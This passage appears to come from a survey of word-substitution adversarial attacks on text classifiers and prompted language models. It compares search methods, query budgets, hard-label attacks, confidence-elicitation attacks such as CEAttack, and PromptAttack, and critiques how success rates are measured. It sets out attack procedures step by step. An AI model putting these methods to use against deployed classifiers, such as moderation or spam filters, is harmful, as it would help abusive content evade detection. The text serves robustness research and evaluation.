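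Local search also works on a single text, but it can revise earlier replacements. From "The acting was consistently sterling", it could replace another word, restore "superb", or exchange "sterling" for "splendid". It tests all such one-word changes, makes the best one, and repeats until the answer flips or no change helps. Liu, Lu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the final text's score relative to the best possible score. The simplest form of the bound guarantees at least half the best possible score if some position has more than two candidates. This form assumes diminishing returns, which their own check found in one text out of 300. The general form gives a weaker guarantee that depends on how strongly the replacements interact.

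### Comparing searches with the same candidates

Researchers who propose a new search often also change the candidates or filters, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Yoo and colleagues point out that TextFooler's comparison with the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues has this problem, because the two attacks filter their texts differently.

To isolate the search, Yoo and colleagues ran every method with the same candidates and the same strict filters, and with no limit on queries. They did this for three sources of candidates. The results against BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews were as follows, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets:

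| Search method | Counter-fitted vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy (deletion) | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Ranked greedy (PWWS score) | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) |
| Full greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam search, 8 texts | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
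| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

Switching from the search that needs the least computation to the one that needs the most raises the success rate by 5 to 21 percentage points. Switching from counter-fitted candidates to HowNet raises it by about 50 points or more with any of the searches, so the candidates and filters matter much more than the search. This doesn't show that HowNet is a better source of synonyms, because only the counter-fitted candidates had to pass a word-similarity test.

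Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and candidates, the genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than beam search in only one and used more queries in 11. Yoo and colleagues tested a slightly stricter version than the original, making it check its recombined texts against the filters. Particle swarm succeeded more often than beam search, but by an average of only 1.2%, and it used about six times as many queries.

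Search methods differ less in success rate on short texts. With counter-fitted candidates on MR, full greedy search succeeded 20.6% of the time with 35 queries, and particle swarm succeeded 21.8% of the time with 2,413. An attacker targeting single sentences therefore has little reason to use particle swarm.

Slower searches change fewer words. With counter-fitted candidates on Yelp, beam search changed 3.2% of the words in the texts where it succeeded, less than half the share for ranked greedy search. This partly makes up for the extra queries, since a reader has fewer odd words to notice.

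Liu, Lu and colleagues tested local search differently. They took five existing attacks, left each one's candidates alone, and replaced only the search. The tests covered 26 combinations of attack, task and model, using texts of 10 to 100 words and counting any text with more than a quarter of its words changed as a failure. Local search had the higher success rate in 25 of the 26. Some of the results were:

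| Attack whose search they replaced | Target | Original search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm with sememes | BERT, SST-2 | 89.4% (1,642 queries) | 89.6% (344) |
| Particle swarm with sememes | BERT, IMDB | 94.8% (5,375) | 94.2% (4,332) |
| Genetic algorithm | LSTM, IMDB | 94.6% (2,257) | 99.3% (665) |
| TextFooler | BERT, MR | 78.6% (128) | 92.9% (614) |
| PWWS | Word-CNN, IMDB | 82.8% (153) | 85.6% (599) |

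LSTMs and Word-CNNs are older kinds of neural network than BERT. Local search's main advantage over the population methods is that it needs fewer queries. It succeeds more often than ranked greedy search but needs four or five times as many queries. Three volunteers judged that 78% of the texts it produced against BERT on SST-2 kept their original sentiment. The figure was 79% for particle swarm and only 87% for unaltered texts, so local search does not appear to have won by distorting the reviews more.

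Of the methods tested, local search seems to be the best general choice when the attacker can see probabilities and can make several hundred queries per text. Neither study compared it with beam search.

### Query budgets

An attacker may have a limited number of queries, so Yoo and colleagues reran their comparison with a cap on queries per text. On Yelp and MR, ranked greedy search did well with small budgets, but full greedy and beam search did better as the cap rose. With the smallest budgets, replacing words in random order worked better than ranking them by deletion, because the ranking has to test every word before the attack can replace any. On SNLI, the ranking often used more queries than it saved. With counter-fitted candidates against BERT, full greedy search needed 7 queries per success and ranked greedy search needed 22, at about the same success rate.

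The budget can also change which of two published attacks does better. In 2026 tests by Guo and colleagues on one dataset, TextBugger, which can misspell words as well as replace them, succeeded more often than TextFooler under a "tiny" budget (42% to 26%). The two were level at 75% under a "tight" budget, and TextFooler led by 96% to 78% under a "moderate" one. TextBugger may do better under the tiny budget because it finds the important sentences first, so it doesn't have to test every word in the text.

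*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limited TextFooler to 100 queries per text and measured success rates on IMDB of 7.1% against BERT, 7.4% against an LSTM and 10.2% against a convolutional network. Without a limit, Jin and colleagues' results on similar models work out to 85%, 99.7% and 100%, in the same order.

Text length explains most of the gap. The average IMDB review has 215 words, so TextFooler would need 215 queries just to rank them. On a typical review, the budget is gone before the attack has replaced anything. The same pattern shows up across datasets when BERT is the target:

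| Dataset | Average words | Queries used without a limit | Success without a limit | Success with 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 166 | 87% | 47% |
| AG News | 43 | 357 | 87% | 19% |
| Yelp | 152 | 827 | 93% | 15% |
| IMDB | 215 | 1,134 | 85% | 7% |

The unlimited figures come from Jin and colleagues and the limited ones from Liu, Zhang and colleagues, who trained their own classifiers, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the 7% on IMDB clearly reflects the budget more than BERT's ability to withstand synonyms.

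In the same tests, SEP-Attack had a budget of 10 queries and reached 99.1% against BERT on IMDB. It can do this because it searches on other models. To attack BERT, the researchers used four source models trained for the same task: ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network. The attack works as follows:

1. Choose four sets of weights for the source models, as different from one another as possible. Each set gives a different combined confidence score.
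2. For each set, rank the words by deletion and replace them in turn with the candidates that lower the score most. Continue somewhat past the limit on how much the text may change.
3. Put original words back, starting with those whose return does the least to restore the models' confidence, until the text is within the limit again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to ten times per set, which gives up to 40 altered texts.
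5. Test each text by making small further substitutions, and prefer those that keep fooling the source models.
6. Send the top ten to the target. The attack succeeds if any one of them gets a wrong answer.

The budget counts only the last step. Queries to the source models don't count towards it, although they take time. The paper lists 245 seconds on Yelp and 21 on AG News, apparently per text. The comparison with TextFooler is therefore fair for an attacker who owns suitable source models and worries about the target's query limit, but it is little evidence of which search is more efficient. A good part of the advantage comes from running the search on source models, since an older method that runs TextFooler on them and sends the results to the target reached 37.4% against BERT on IMDB with 10 queries, five times TextFooler's rate with 100.

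SEP-Attack's more elaborate parts seem to contribute less. On AG News, replacing its weights with random ones lowered success from 58.8% to 57.3%, and skipping the selection in step 5 lowered it to 58.4%. For Yelp, the paper reports 99.1% success for the full attack in the test of step 5, but 93.0% in its other tests. The 99.1% may be a copying error, since it is also the IMDB result. If so, the selection step added almost nothing on Yelp either.

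The attack was weaker against prompted models. With the same kind of source models, it overturned 38.7% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers on AG News and 65.0% on Yelp, and 32.3% and 64.4% of GPT-3.5's. Against a Google Cloud sentiment service, its success rate was 75.3% on 100 Yelp reviews, compared with 37.1% for the best attack that queried the service directly, with 100 queries.

The query budget also matters for attacks that see only the model's predicted labels. *PivotAttack* (2026) compared several of these attacks on a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model, with budgets of 50 to 500 queries per text, and found that its own attack's lead grew with the budget.

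### Large target models

Even with no limit on queries, a large target makes the search slow. Li, Chen and colleagues timed three older attacks, together with their own, on IMDB reviews:

| Attack | Seconds per text, LLaMA-2 | Seconds per text, BERT |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1,034 | 32 |
| BERT-Attack | 1,126 | 29 |
| SDM-Attack | 983 | 21 |
| TF-Attack | 123 | 14 |

At that speed, BERT-Attack would need about 8 hours to attack 1,000 reviews on BERT and 13 days on LLaMA-2. On BERT, the steps took similar amounts of time. On LLaMA-2, scoring the words and trying the replacements, the two steps that query the target, took over 80% of the time. Finding candidates takes the same time whatever the target is, but each query to LLaMA-2 has to run a model with 7 billion parameters.

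Part of this delay is probably avoidable. The deletions that produce the importance scores don't depend on one another, so an attacker with enough hardware could run them all at once, and could do the same with the candidates at one position. The attacker would only have to wait for the model's output before moving from one word to the next. This would save time but wouldn't reduce the number of queries, so an attacker who pays per query would pay the same amount.

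TF-Attack reduces the number of queries instead. It asks ChatGPT to sort the words of the review into five levels by their effect on the sentiment, so one request to another model takes the place of all the deletion queries. It then replaces words on the same level together. When Li, Chen and colleagues added these levels to BERT-Attack, the time fell by about 70% and the success rate rose from 84.2% to 86.9%. ChatGPT's ranking was therefore at least as useful as the target's scores, which on LLaMA-2 barely differed from word to word. The complete TF-Attack also adds misspellings, stray punctuation and meaningless user names, so its success rates don't measure word substitution alone. It still uses the target's probabilities to judge the replacements, though not to rank the words.

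## Attacking a model that returns only text

The searches in the previous section compare replacements by the probability the model gives the right label. A prompted model behind a company's interface might return only the label, without its probability. If it answers "Positive" to a review whether the word used is "superb" or "sterling", the attacker can't tell whether the replacement helped. Importance scores fail for the same reason. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that deleting one word hardly ever changes the label, so almost every word would score zero.

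Turning the reply into a label can also introduce errors. A program that looks for the word "negative" would misread a reply such as "This is not a negative review". If researchers count every reply except the right label as an error, a hedged reply counts as a successful attack. Formento and colleagues reduce the risk by telling the model to give only the labels.

Replies can also vary between runs because a language model usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose a model mislabels a certain review in 5% of runs, regardless of any harmless changes to the text. An attacker who submits 20 versions and stops at the first wrong answer would succeed by chance 64% of the time. Formento and colleagues avoid most of this problem by setting the temperature close to zero in their main tests. Researchers could also submit the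 final text several times and count a success only if the answer stays wrong.

### When the weights are open

An attacker who can run the model on their own hardware can recover the probabilities. A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and at each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The attacker reads the scores at the point where the answer begins and keeps only those of the possible labels. With two labels and scores s₊ and s₋:

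P(positive) = e^s₊ / (e^s₊ + e^s₋)

If "positive" scores 6 and "negative" scores 4, the probability of a positive answer is 0.88. If a substitution changes the scores to 5 and 4.5, the probability falls to 0.62. The reply is "Positive" both times, but the attacker can now see the drop in probability and run TextFooler or any other search that needs probabilities.

A label such as "Science and Technology" takes up several tokens, which complicates the calculation. Formento and colleagues list a few ways to estimate confidence from token scores, such as using only the first token or averaging over the whole reply. They also warn that these scores mainly reflect the choice of words. For example, a model might divide its probability between "Positive" and "The review is positive", though both mean the same thing. Comparing only the label tokens reduces this problem.

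### Working backward from a text that fools the model

An attacker who sees only the model's labels can learn from them once the text is misclassified. If the label is still wrong after another change, the attacker knows that change can be kept. Most hard-label attacks therefore begin by replacing many words at once to cause an error, then use their remaining queries to bring the text closer to the original.

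Suppose a model labels "A warm, funny and thoroughly engaging film" positive, and random synonyms turn it into "A cordial, odd and altogether interesting movie", which the model labels negative. The attack might continue like this (the answers are invented):

1. Restore "film". The answer is still negative, so "film" stays.
2. Restore "thoroughly". The answer is still negative, so it stays.
3. Restore "funny". The answer is still negative, so it stays.
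4. Restore "engaging". The answer becomes positive, so the attack puts "interesting" back.
5. Restore "warm". The answer becomes positive, so the attack puts "cordial" back.

That leaves "A cordial, funny and thoroughly interesting film", with two words changed instead of five. The attack can then try closer synonyms for those two words, such as "absorbing" for "interesting", and keep any that leave the answer negative, though every step requires a query.

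The 2020 hard-label attack described in the first section, now usually called HLBB, runs a genetic algorithm after its restoration step. According to *TextHacker* (2022), the algorithm is meant to reduce the difference between the altered text and the original. *HQA-Attack* (2024) reports that it uses many queries because it maintains a large population of altered texts. Later attacks mostly try to reduce this difference with fewer queries.

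*TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) uses word vectors to make the repair. For each position, the attack subtracts the original word's vector from the replacement's. If "film" had the vector (2, 5) and its replacement "footage" had (5, 1), the difference would be (3, −4), with length 5. Replacing "film" with "movie" at (2, 4) would give (0, −1), with length 1, and an unchanged word gives zero. These differences form a matrix with one row per word. The attack then adjusts the matrix to keep the whole text similar to the original, keep each replacement close to the word it replaced, and leave as many rows as possible at zero. After an adjustment, the attack must turn the rows back into real words, because it can only submit text.

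*SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) works with the words directly, much as in the example above. It restores as many original words as it can, then swaps the remaining replacements for synonyms that bring the text closer to the original. To save queries, it sets an order for the replacements and finds an "anchor" synonym for each word, so it doesn't have to try every synonym.

Both attacks depend on the randomly altered text they start from. If that text doesn't fool the model, the attack has nothing to repair, and if it fools the model only because one word is badly wrong, the attack may never remove that word.

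### Word importance from labels

Zhu and colleagues wanted a hard-label attack that could start from the original text, as TextFooler does. Since deleting one word rarely changes the answer, LimeAttack masks several words at a time, chosen at random. It makes as many masked versions as the text has words and asks the target for a label for each. It then fits a simple linear model to the answers:

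g(x) = θ₀ + θ₁v₁ + θ₂v₂ + … + θₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is masked, and the fitted model should output a value near 1 for the right label and near 0 for a wrong one. The attack uses the weight θᵢ as the importance of word i. The fit gives more influence to versions that are closer to the original. This technique, called LIME, was introduced in 2016 to explain a model's answers, and the attack is named after it.

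Suppose an attacker masks "funny", "touching" and "superbly" in every combination in "Funny, touching and superbly acted", which gives eight versions. The model answers "positive" for all four versions where "touching" is visible, but for only one of the four where it is masked, the one that still shows both other words. With all versions weighted equally, the fitted weight of "touching" is 4/4 − 1/4 = 0.75, while "funny" and "superbly" each get 3/4 − 2/4 = 0.25. If the attacker had masked only "touching", the answer would have stayed positive, and the attacker would not have learned that the word matters.

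LimeAttack then replaces the words in order of importance, with candidates from counter-fitted vectors. It uses a beam search that keeps ten versions of the text between steps. Because the attacker can't see the probability of the right label, which an ordinary beam search would use to choose versions, LimeAttack keeps roughly a third for being the most similar to the original, a third for being the least similar, and a third at random. The least similar versions are more likely to change the answer, and the most similar ones are more likely to be acceptable if they change it.

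With 1,000 queries per text, LimeAttack's success rate against BERT on MR was 39.3%, compared with 30.1% when it chose words at random. On SST-2 the figures were 36.5% and 32.1%. The mixed selection also did better on MR than keeping only the most similar versions (35.8%) or only the least similar (31.5%).

Zhu and colleagues then gave LimeAttack and four older hard-label attacks 100 queries per text and let them change at most 10% of the words. These were the success rates against BERT:

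| Attack | MR | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 26.6% | 23.0% | 12.7% | 36.3% |
| TextHoaxer | 27.0% | 24.9% | 9.8% | 32.7% |
| LeapAttack | 26.5% | 26.1% | 13.7% | 34.1% |
| TextHacker | 26.5% | 25.4% | 12.9% | 31.3% |
| LimeAttack | 29.2% | 27.8% | 14.6% | 37.4% |

Yahoo is another text classification dataset, and LeapAttack is related to TextHoaxer and dates from the same year. LimeAttack came first on every dataset, but by only about one or two points over the next best attack. It uses one query per word to rank the words, so on a 43-word news item it uses nearly half the query budget before it replaces anything.

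LimeAttack also worked on some early prompted models. On 100 reviews from MR, again with 100 queries each, it succeeded on 25% of the reviews against ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and 61% against an older GPT-3 model. The sample was small, and OpenAI has since replaced both models, but the results show that labels alone can be enough to guide an attack on a large model.

### Asking the model how confident it is

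Formento and colleagues call their makeshift probability confidence elicitation. For each version of the text, their attack sends two prompts:

1. The first asks for the model's k best guesses at the label, as a list. They set k to 20 for SST-2 and AG News and to 6 for StrategyQA.
2. The second repeats the text and the guesses, and asks for a confidence level for each guess: "Highest", "High", "Medium", "Low" or "Lowest".

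The levels count as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and each guess adds one extra point to its label. A label's score is its share of all the points. The points are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to 1, and the shares are the distribution's mean.

Suppose the model makes only four guesses about a review: positive, positive, positive and negative, with the levels High, Medium, Medium and Low. High is worth 5 points, Medium 4 and Low 3, so "positive" gets 5 + 4 + 4 = 13 points and "negative" gets 3. The score for "positive" is 13/16 = 0.81. (This leaves out a constant of 1 that the method also adds.) After a substitution, the guesses are the same but the levels are Medium, Low, Low and Medium. "Positive" now gets 10 points and "negative" gets 4, so the score falls to 10/14 = 0.71. The answer is still "positive", but the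 lower score gives the attacker a reason to keep the substitution.

Under this scoring, even a guess with the "Lowest" confidence counts in its label's favor. If all 20 guesses are positive, the score is close to 1 whether the model rates them all "Highest" or all "Lowest". The attack therefore gets a useful signal mainly when the model splits its guesses between labels.

The rest of the attack, which Formento and colleagues call CEAttack, is a greedy search. It picks up to five words at random, tries synonyms for each from counter-fitted word vectors, and keeps a substitution if it lowers the score of the current label.

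The method relies on a model's stated confidence being somewhat related to its reliability. Formento and colleagues tested this by sorting answers into ten groups by score and comparing each group's average score with the share of its answers that were correct. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average gap was 0.13 on SST-2, 0.14 on AG News and 0.05 on StrategyQA. The small gap on StrategyQA is weak evidence that the scores are useful, because a model that was always 60% confident and right 60% of the time would have no gap, yet its scores would not help identify which answers were right. On a measure of how well the scores separate the labels, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Llama reached 0.97 on SST-2 but only 0.66 on StrategyQA.

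An attacker can use inaccurate probabilities, provided the score falls more often than not as the text gets closer to causing a wrong answer.

### Four attacks compared

Formento and colleagues tested CEAttack on 500 texts from each dataset, against Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a similar-sized model from the French company Mistral. They compared it with TextHoaxer, SSPAttack and an unguided attack, "Self-Fool Word Sub", in which the target model itself replaces words with synonyms and tries again, up to 20 times, if its answer stays right. The table gives the share of correct answers that each attack overturned, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets:

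| Target and dataset | Unguided | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | CEAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SST-2 | 2.2% | 8.4% (171) | 9.7% (83) | 19.7% (26) |
| Llama, AG News | 0.3% | 19.4% (100) | 26.7% (153) | 30.7% (42) |
| Llama, StrategyQA | 1.7% | 24.7% (52) | 29.7% (20) | 45.7% (11) |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 3.6% | 16.1% (184) | 14.1% (73) | 17.9% (25) |
| Mistral, AG News | no result | 26.4% (77) | 20.0% (159) | 38.3% (43) |
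| Mistral, StrategyQA | 1.2% | 26.2% (46) | 31.0% (21) | 39.3% (11) |

CEAttack had the highest success rate in all six comparisons and used the fewest queries per success. Its lead varied a lot. Against Llama on SST-2 it succeeded twice as often as SSPAttack, but against Mistral on the same dataset it beat TextHoaxer by about eight reviews, which could easily be chance. The high rates on StrategyQA are partly due to the models' low accuracy. They answered only about 60% of the yes/no questions correctly, so many of their right answers were probably close to guesses.

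The query counts help explain why SSPAttack did poorly. Against Llama on SST-2, it used 83 queries per successful attack but only 11 per text overall. With a success rate of 9.7%, that leaves about three queries for each failed attempt, and the same calculation gives three or four on the other two datasets. So when SSPAttack failed, it seems to have failed at the start, because its heavily altered text didn't fool the model. CEAttack doesn't need to fool the model at the start, since it can make progress while the model's answer is still right.

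Each CEAttack query uses many tokens, however, because it involves two prompts and long lists of guesses and confidence levels. On SST-2 with Llama, TextHoaxer took 6.5 hours to get through the 500 reviews, CEAttack took 17.5 and SSPAttack took 23. An attacker who pays by the token or has a limited number of calls needs more than the query counts in the table to compare the attacks.

When Formento and colleagues asked Llama for a single guess and a confidence between 0 and 1, the attack's success rate fell from 19.7% to 16.7% on SST-2 and from 45.7% to 25.9% on StrategyQA. They also considered estimating confidence by running the model 20 times at a high temperature and counting the answers. The estimates were of similar quality, but the attack would need 20 runs for every version of the text it tried.

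CEAttack generally succeeded more often when it ranked words by how much deleting each one changed the model's elicited confidence, used in place of a probability. Against Llama on SST-2, success rose from 19.7% to 28.3%, and queries per success rose from 26 to 36. Against Mistral on AG News, success rose from 38.3% to 49.6%. The one exception was Llama on StrategyQA, where success fell by about one percentage point. Giving the attack more synonyms also helped. In a smaller test on about 100 SST-2 reviews, Llama's answers changed 8% of the time with one synonym per word, 20% with ten and 33% with fifty, while queries per success rose from 5 to 79.

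CEAttack reached a 28% success rate against GPT-4o on SST-2 when it used both improvements and was allowed to change more words. The ordinary version, with 20 synonyms per word, reached 14.6%, and SSPAttack reached 5.3%. On AG News, even the stronger version reached only 14.8% and needed 412 queries per success. Formento and colleagues used only about 100 texts per dataset for these tests, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

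They also repeated the main experiment at a temperature of 0.7, which is closer to ordinary use. CEAttack's success rate rose in all six cases, from 19.7% to 35.8% against Llama on SST-2 and from 38.3% to 78.4% against Mistral on AG News. SSPAttack's rate fell in four cases and rose only on StrategyQA. Some of CEAttack's gain may be luck, since, as described earlier, a model that answers partly at random eventually gives a wrong answer to one of many similar texts. The results at a temperature near zero are therefore better evidence of the effect of the substitutions.

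Formento and colleagues suggest that operators try to detect these attacks by looking for users who send many slightly different versions of the same text, who ask for confidence levels, or whose queries produce steadily falling confidence. They don't recommend training models to hide their uncertainty, because honest users need to know when an answer is unreliable.

### Having the model write the attack

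The unguided attack in the table is a simplified form of PromptAttack, which Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM can Fool Itself*, introduced as a cheap way to test large models. PromptAttack has no candidate set and no search. It sends the target model one prompt with three parts:

- the original text with its correct label;
- the objective, which is a new text that keeps the meaning but "should be classified as" one of the other labels;
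- an instruction for how to change the text.

The attack then gives the new text back to the same model as an ordinary input and checks whether the answer is wrong. The objective is a little contradictory, because a text with the same meaning should get the same label. A model could change the label by writing a review that really is negative.

To guard against this, Xu and colleagues filter the results. For changes to characters or words, they reject any text in which more than 15% of the words differ from the original. They also require a minimum similarity score. A rejected text counts as a failed attack.

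PromptAttack has nine instructions, three each for characters, words and whole sentences. Only one of them asks for word substitution. Here are the success rates of each instruction against GPT-3.5 on SST-2, first on its own and then with five worked examples added to the prompt:

| Instruction | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Misspell up to two words | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| Change up to two letters | 17.8% | 18.9% |
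| Add up to two characters at the end | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| Replace up to two words with synonyms | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| Delete up to two unimportant words | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Add up to two neutral words | 21.7% | 33.7% |
| Add a meaningless user name at the end | 22.4% | 25.8% |
| Paraphrase the sentence | 10.4% | 39.2% |
| Change the sentence structure | 17.6% | 48.9% |

The headline results were much higher because they combined all nine instructions, and an attack counted as successful if any of them worked. With examples, the combined attack overturned 75.2% of GPT-3.5's correct answers on SST-2 and 48.3% on average across six test sets, which also covered entailment and duplicate questions. Without examples, it averaged 50.8% against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 63.2% against the 13-billion-parameter version.

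Those figures are a poor guide to word substitution. Averaged over the six test sets, the synonym instruction had the lowest success rate of the nine, at 3.2% without examples and 6.8% with them. The filter partly explains this, because replacing two words exceeds the 15% limit in any text of fewer than 14 words. But Formento and colleagues, who let the model try up to 20 times, also found success rates below 4%. In both versions, the model gets no feedback on which words matter or whether its last attempt came close. LimeAttack, which uses the returned labels, succeeded against 25% of film reviews with GPT-3.5, although the two experiments used different samples and limits.

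By late 2025, the full set of instructions had stopped working too, at least on some tasks. In November 2025, Sultana and colleagues reported in *From Insight to Exploit* that they had tried PromptAttack on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. They used its strongest version, with all nine instructions and worked examples, and removed the filters to give it the best chance. These were its success rates:

| Dataset | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
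|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 1.0% | 0% |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 0% | 1.1% |
| Toxic comments | 0% | 0% |
| False political claims | 1.2% | 0% |
| Other spam | 0% | 0% |

The tasks changed along with the models, so the fall from 48% to about 1% can't be credited to better models alone. Sultana and colleagues started with 100 to 300 texts per dataset, taking the toxic comments and false claims from the most severe categories, and attacked only the texts that the models had correctly flagged. A couple of synonyms or a stray user name is unlikely to make an abusive comment look harmless, whereas a small change may be enough to alter how a model classifies a lukewarm film review. Attacks in the same study that went beyond word substitution, by having language models rewrite the whole text using feedback from failed attempts, succeeded far more often.

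## Measuring success and checking that the meaning survived

Researchers usually calculate an attack's success rate from two accuracies. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of unaltered texts that the model gets right. Accuracy under attack (AUA) is the share it still gets right after the attack has tried to change each one. Then:

attack success rate = (CA − AUA) / CA

When Formento and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SST-2, its accuracy fell from 90.56% to 72.69%. Dividing the drop of 17.87 percentage points by the original accuracy gives a success rate of 19.7%. These percentages fit a test of 498 reviews in which the model initially got 451 right and the attack overturned 89 of those.

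### What to divide by

Dividing the 89 by all 498 reviews would give 17.9%, which measures how much the model's overall accuracy fell. This is close to the success rate because the model made few errors before the attack. On AG News, the same attack cut Llama's accuracy by about 19 points, from 62% to 43%. The drop was similar to that on SST-2, but the success rate was higher, at 31%, because Llama had classified fewer examples correctly before the attack. Accuracy under attack can also mislead. Llama's was 43% on AG News and 73% on SST-2, but almost all of that gap existed before the attack.

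A researcher can also count altered versions instead of texts. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, made at least 100 misspelled versions of each SST-2 review in their sample and gave them to RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT. With 5% of the characters changed, the model labeled 90.1% of the versions correctly on average, but it got every version right for only 35.5% of the reviews. It labeled 95.3% of the unaltered reviews correctly, so the attack's success rate is about 5% per version and 63% per review. The per-version rate is closer to what happens when an ordinary user mistypes, while the per-review rate is closer to what an attacker with 100 tries can do. Published success rates for word substitution are nearly always per text, like the per-review rate here.

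### Sampling error

A success rate from a few hundred texts would come out somewhat differently on another few hundred. For a success rate p on n attacked texts, the usual 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of texts that the model got right at first, since the attack leaves the others alone. For the 19.7% on SST-2, n is 451 and the margin is 3.7 points, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 16% to 23%. Here are the margins for some other sample sizes:

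| Texts attacked | Margin at a 20% success rate | Margin at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±3.5 points | ±4.4 points |
| 285 | ±4.6 points | ±5.8 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 points | ±9.8 points |

If a model's clean accuracy is 57%, a test on 500 texts includes only 285 attacked texts. Accuracy that low is plausible, since Llama and Mistral both scored only about 60% on StrategyQA.

The margin on a difference between two attacks is larger than the margin on either one. Against Llama on SST-2, CEAttack's success rate was 10 points higher than SSPAttack's, with a margin of about 4.6 points, so the lead is very unlikely to be chance. Against Mistral, CEAttack's lead over TextHoaxer was 1.9 points with a margin of 5. (These margins treat the two attacks as if they had faced separate samples. They faced the same reviews, so someone with the raw results could get a sharper answer by looking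 only at the reviews on which one attack succeeded and the other failed.)

The formula accounts only for chance in which texts were sampled. CEAttack also picks its words at random, so a second run on the same reviews would give a slightly different rate. Attacking a second classifier fine-tuned on the same data would also give a slightly different rate.

### The other numbers a success rate needs

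An attack that may change more words will overturn more answers, but fewer of its texts will keep their meaning. Chen and colleagues measured this by showing three annotators 50 successful adversarial texts for each attack and each share of changed words. A text counted as valid if the majority found that it still deserved its original label and kept the meaning of the part that determines the label. These were the valid shares for two kinds of word substitution:

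| Words changed | Synonyms from WordNet and HowNet | Candidates from a masked language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 46% |
| 10% | 32% | 44% |
| 30% | 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 14% | 20% |
| 80% | 14% | 6% |

Each figure is based on 50 texts, so the margins of error reach about 14 percentage points, but the downward trend is clear. A success rate therefore means little unless the researchers also report how many words the attack changed.

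Studies should also report similarity, although attacks with similar averages can still differ in other ways. In Formento and colleagues' SST-2 tests on Llama, the successful texts of all four attacks had average similarities between 0.87 and 0.89. The averages had little room to differ because the researchers rejected any text below 0.84. Perplexity differed more between attacks. It rose from 70 to 111 for CEAttack's successful texts and from 69 to 144 for SSPAttack's, so SSPAttack made its texts considerably stranger than CEAttack did.

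Both measures cover only successful attacks, and sometimes there are very few. The unguided attack overturned 0.3% of Llama's roughly 300 correct answers on AG News, or one news item, so the average perplexity for that attack is probably the perplexity of that one item.

Researchers should also report the number of queries, including those spent on failed attempts, since an attacker has to pay for those as well.

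### A 94% success rate and two of 0%

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report that TextFooler overturned 93.75% of BERT's correct answers. BERT-Attack overturned none of RoBERTa's correct answers, and TextFooler overturned none from Flan-T5, a Google model that answers in text. They conclude that RoBERTa and Flan-T5 are remarkably resilient, but the experiments are too small and too unclear to support this.

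The BERT test used 100 short texts from SST-2. BERT classified 48 correctly, and TextFooler made it misclassify 45 of those, a success rate of 45/48 = 93.75%. With only 48 texts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 98%. The paper's table divides by 48, but its first formula for the success rate divides by all the texts, which would give 45%.

The bigger problem is the clean accuracy of 48%. SST-2 has only two labels, so random guessing would do as well. RoBERTa-base reached 95.3% on the same dataset in Chen and colleagues' tests. Gidatkar and colleagues used the base models and describe no training on film reviews, so BERT's output layer may still have had random weights. A classifier in that state gives both labels a probability of about one half, and almost any change to the text can change its prediction. If so, we can't infer anything from the 94% about a BERT model that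 has learned the task.

RoBERTa got 7 of the 20 test texts right, and BERT-Attack overturned none of those seven answers. An attack that normally succeeds 35% of the time would fail seven times in a row in about 5% of tests (0.65⁷ = 0.049), so a true success rate of 30% would be compatible with this result. The sample may have been even smaller, because the paper's summary table lists RoBERTa's clean accuracy as 20% instead of 35%, which would leave only four texts to attack. Flan-T5's clean accuracy was also 35%.

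The paper also leaves unclear which task RoBERTa was doing. According to its methods section, RoBERTa answered questions from SQuAD v2, where a model reads a Wikipedia passage and either finds the answer to a question or reports that there is none. But the inputs averaged 8.7 words, which is too short for a passage and a question together. BERT's inputs in its BERT-Attack test had the same average length, so the researchers may have given RoBERTa film reviews as well. TextFooler and BERT-Attack also need the probability of a fixed label, and the paper doesn't explain what served as the label in question answering.

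The attacks did run. BERT-Attack made about 240 queries per text against RoBERTa, four times as many as against BERT, so it was trying replacements without success. But it would also fail against a broken classifier that answers "positive" to everything, because no synonym can change that answer. Such a classifier would still be right about every positive review. An untrained output layer or a program that misreads the model's replies could cause this behavior. A researcher can check for it by counting how often the model gives each answer on the clean texts, or by replacing "wonderful" with "awful" in a few reviews to see whether the answer changes.

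### Random replacements as a control

Some answers would change no matter which words the attacker put in, so a success rate needs a baseline. *How Perturbations Propagate*, the September 2026 study that uses a HotFlip attack, compares each attacked text with a second version that has random tokens from the model's vocabulary at the positions HotFlip changed. Both texts have the same number of changes in the same places, so any difference in their effect must come from the choice of replacements.

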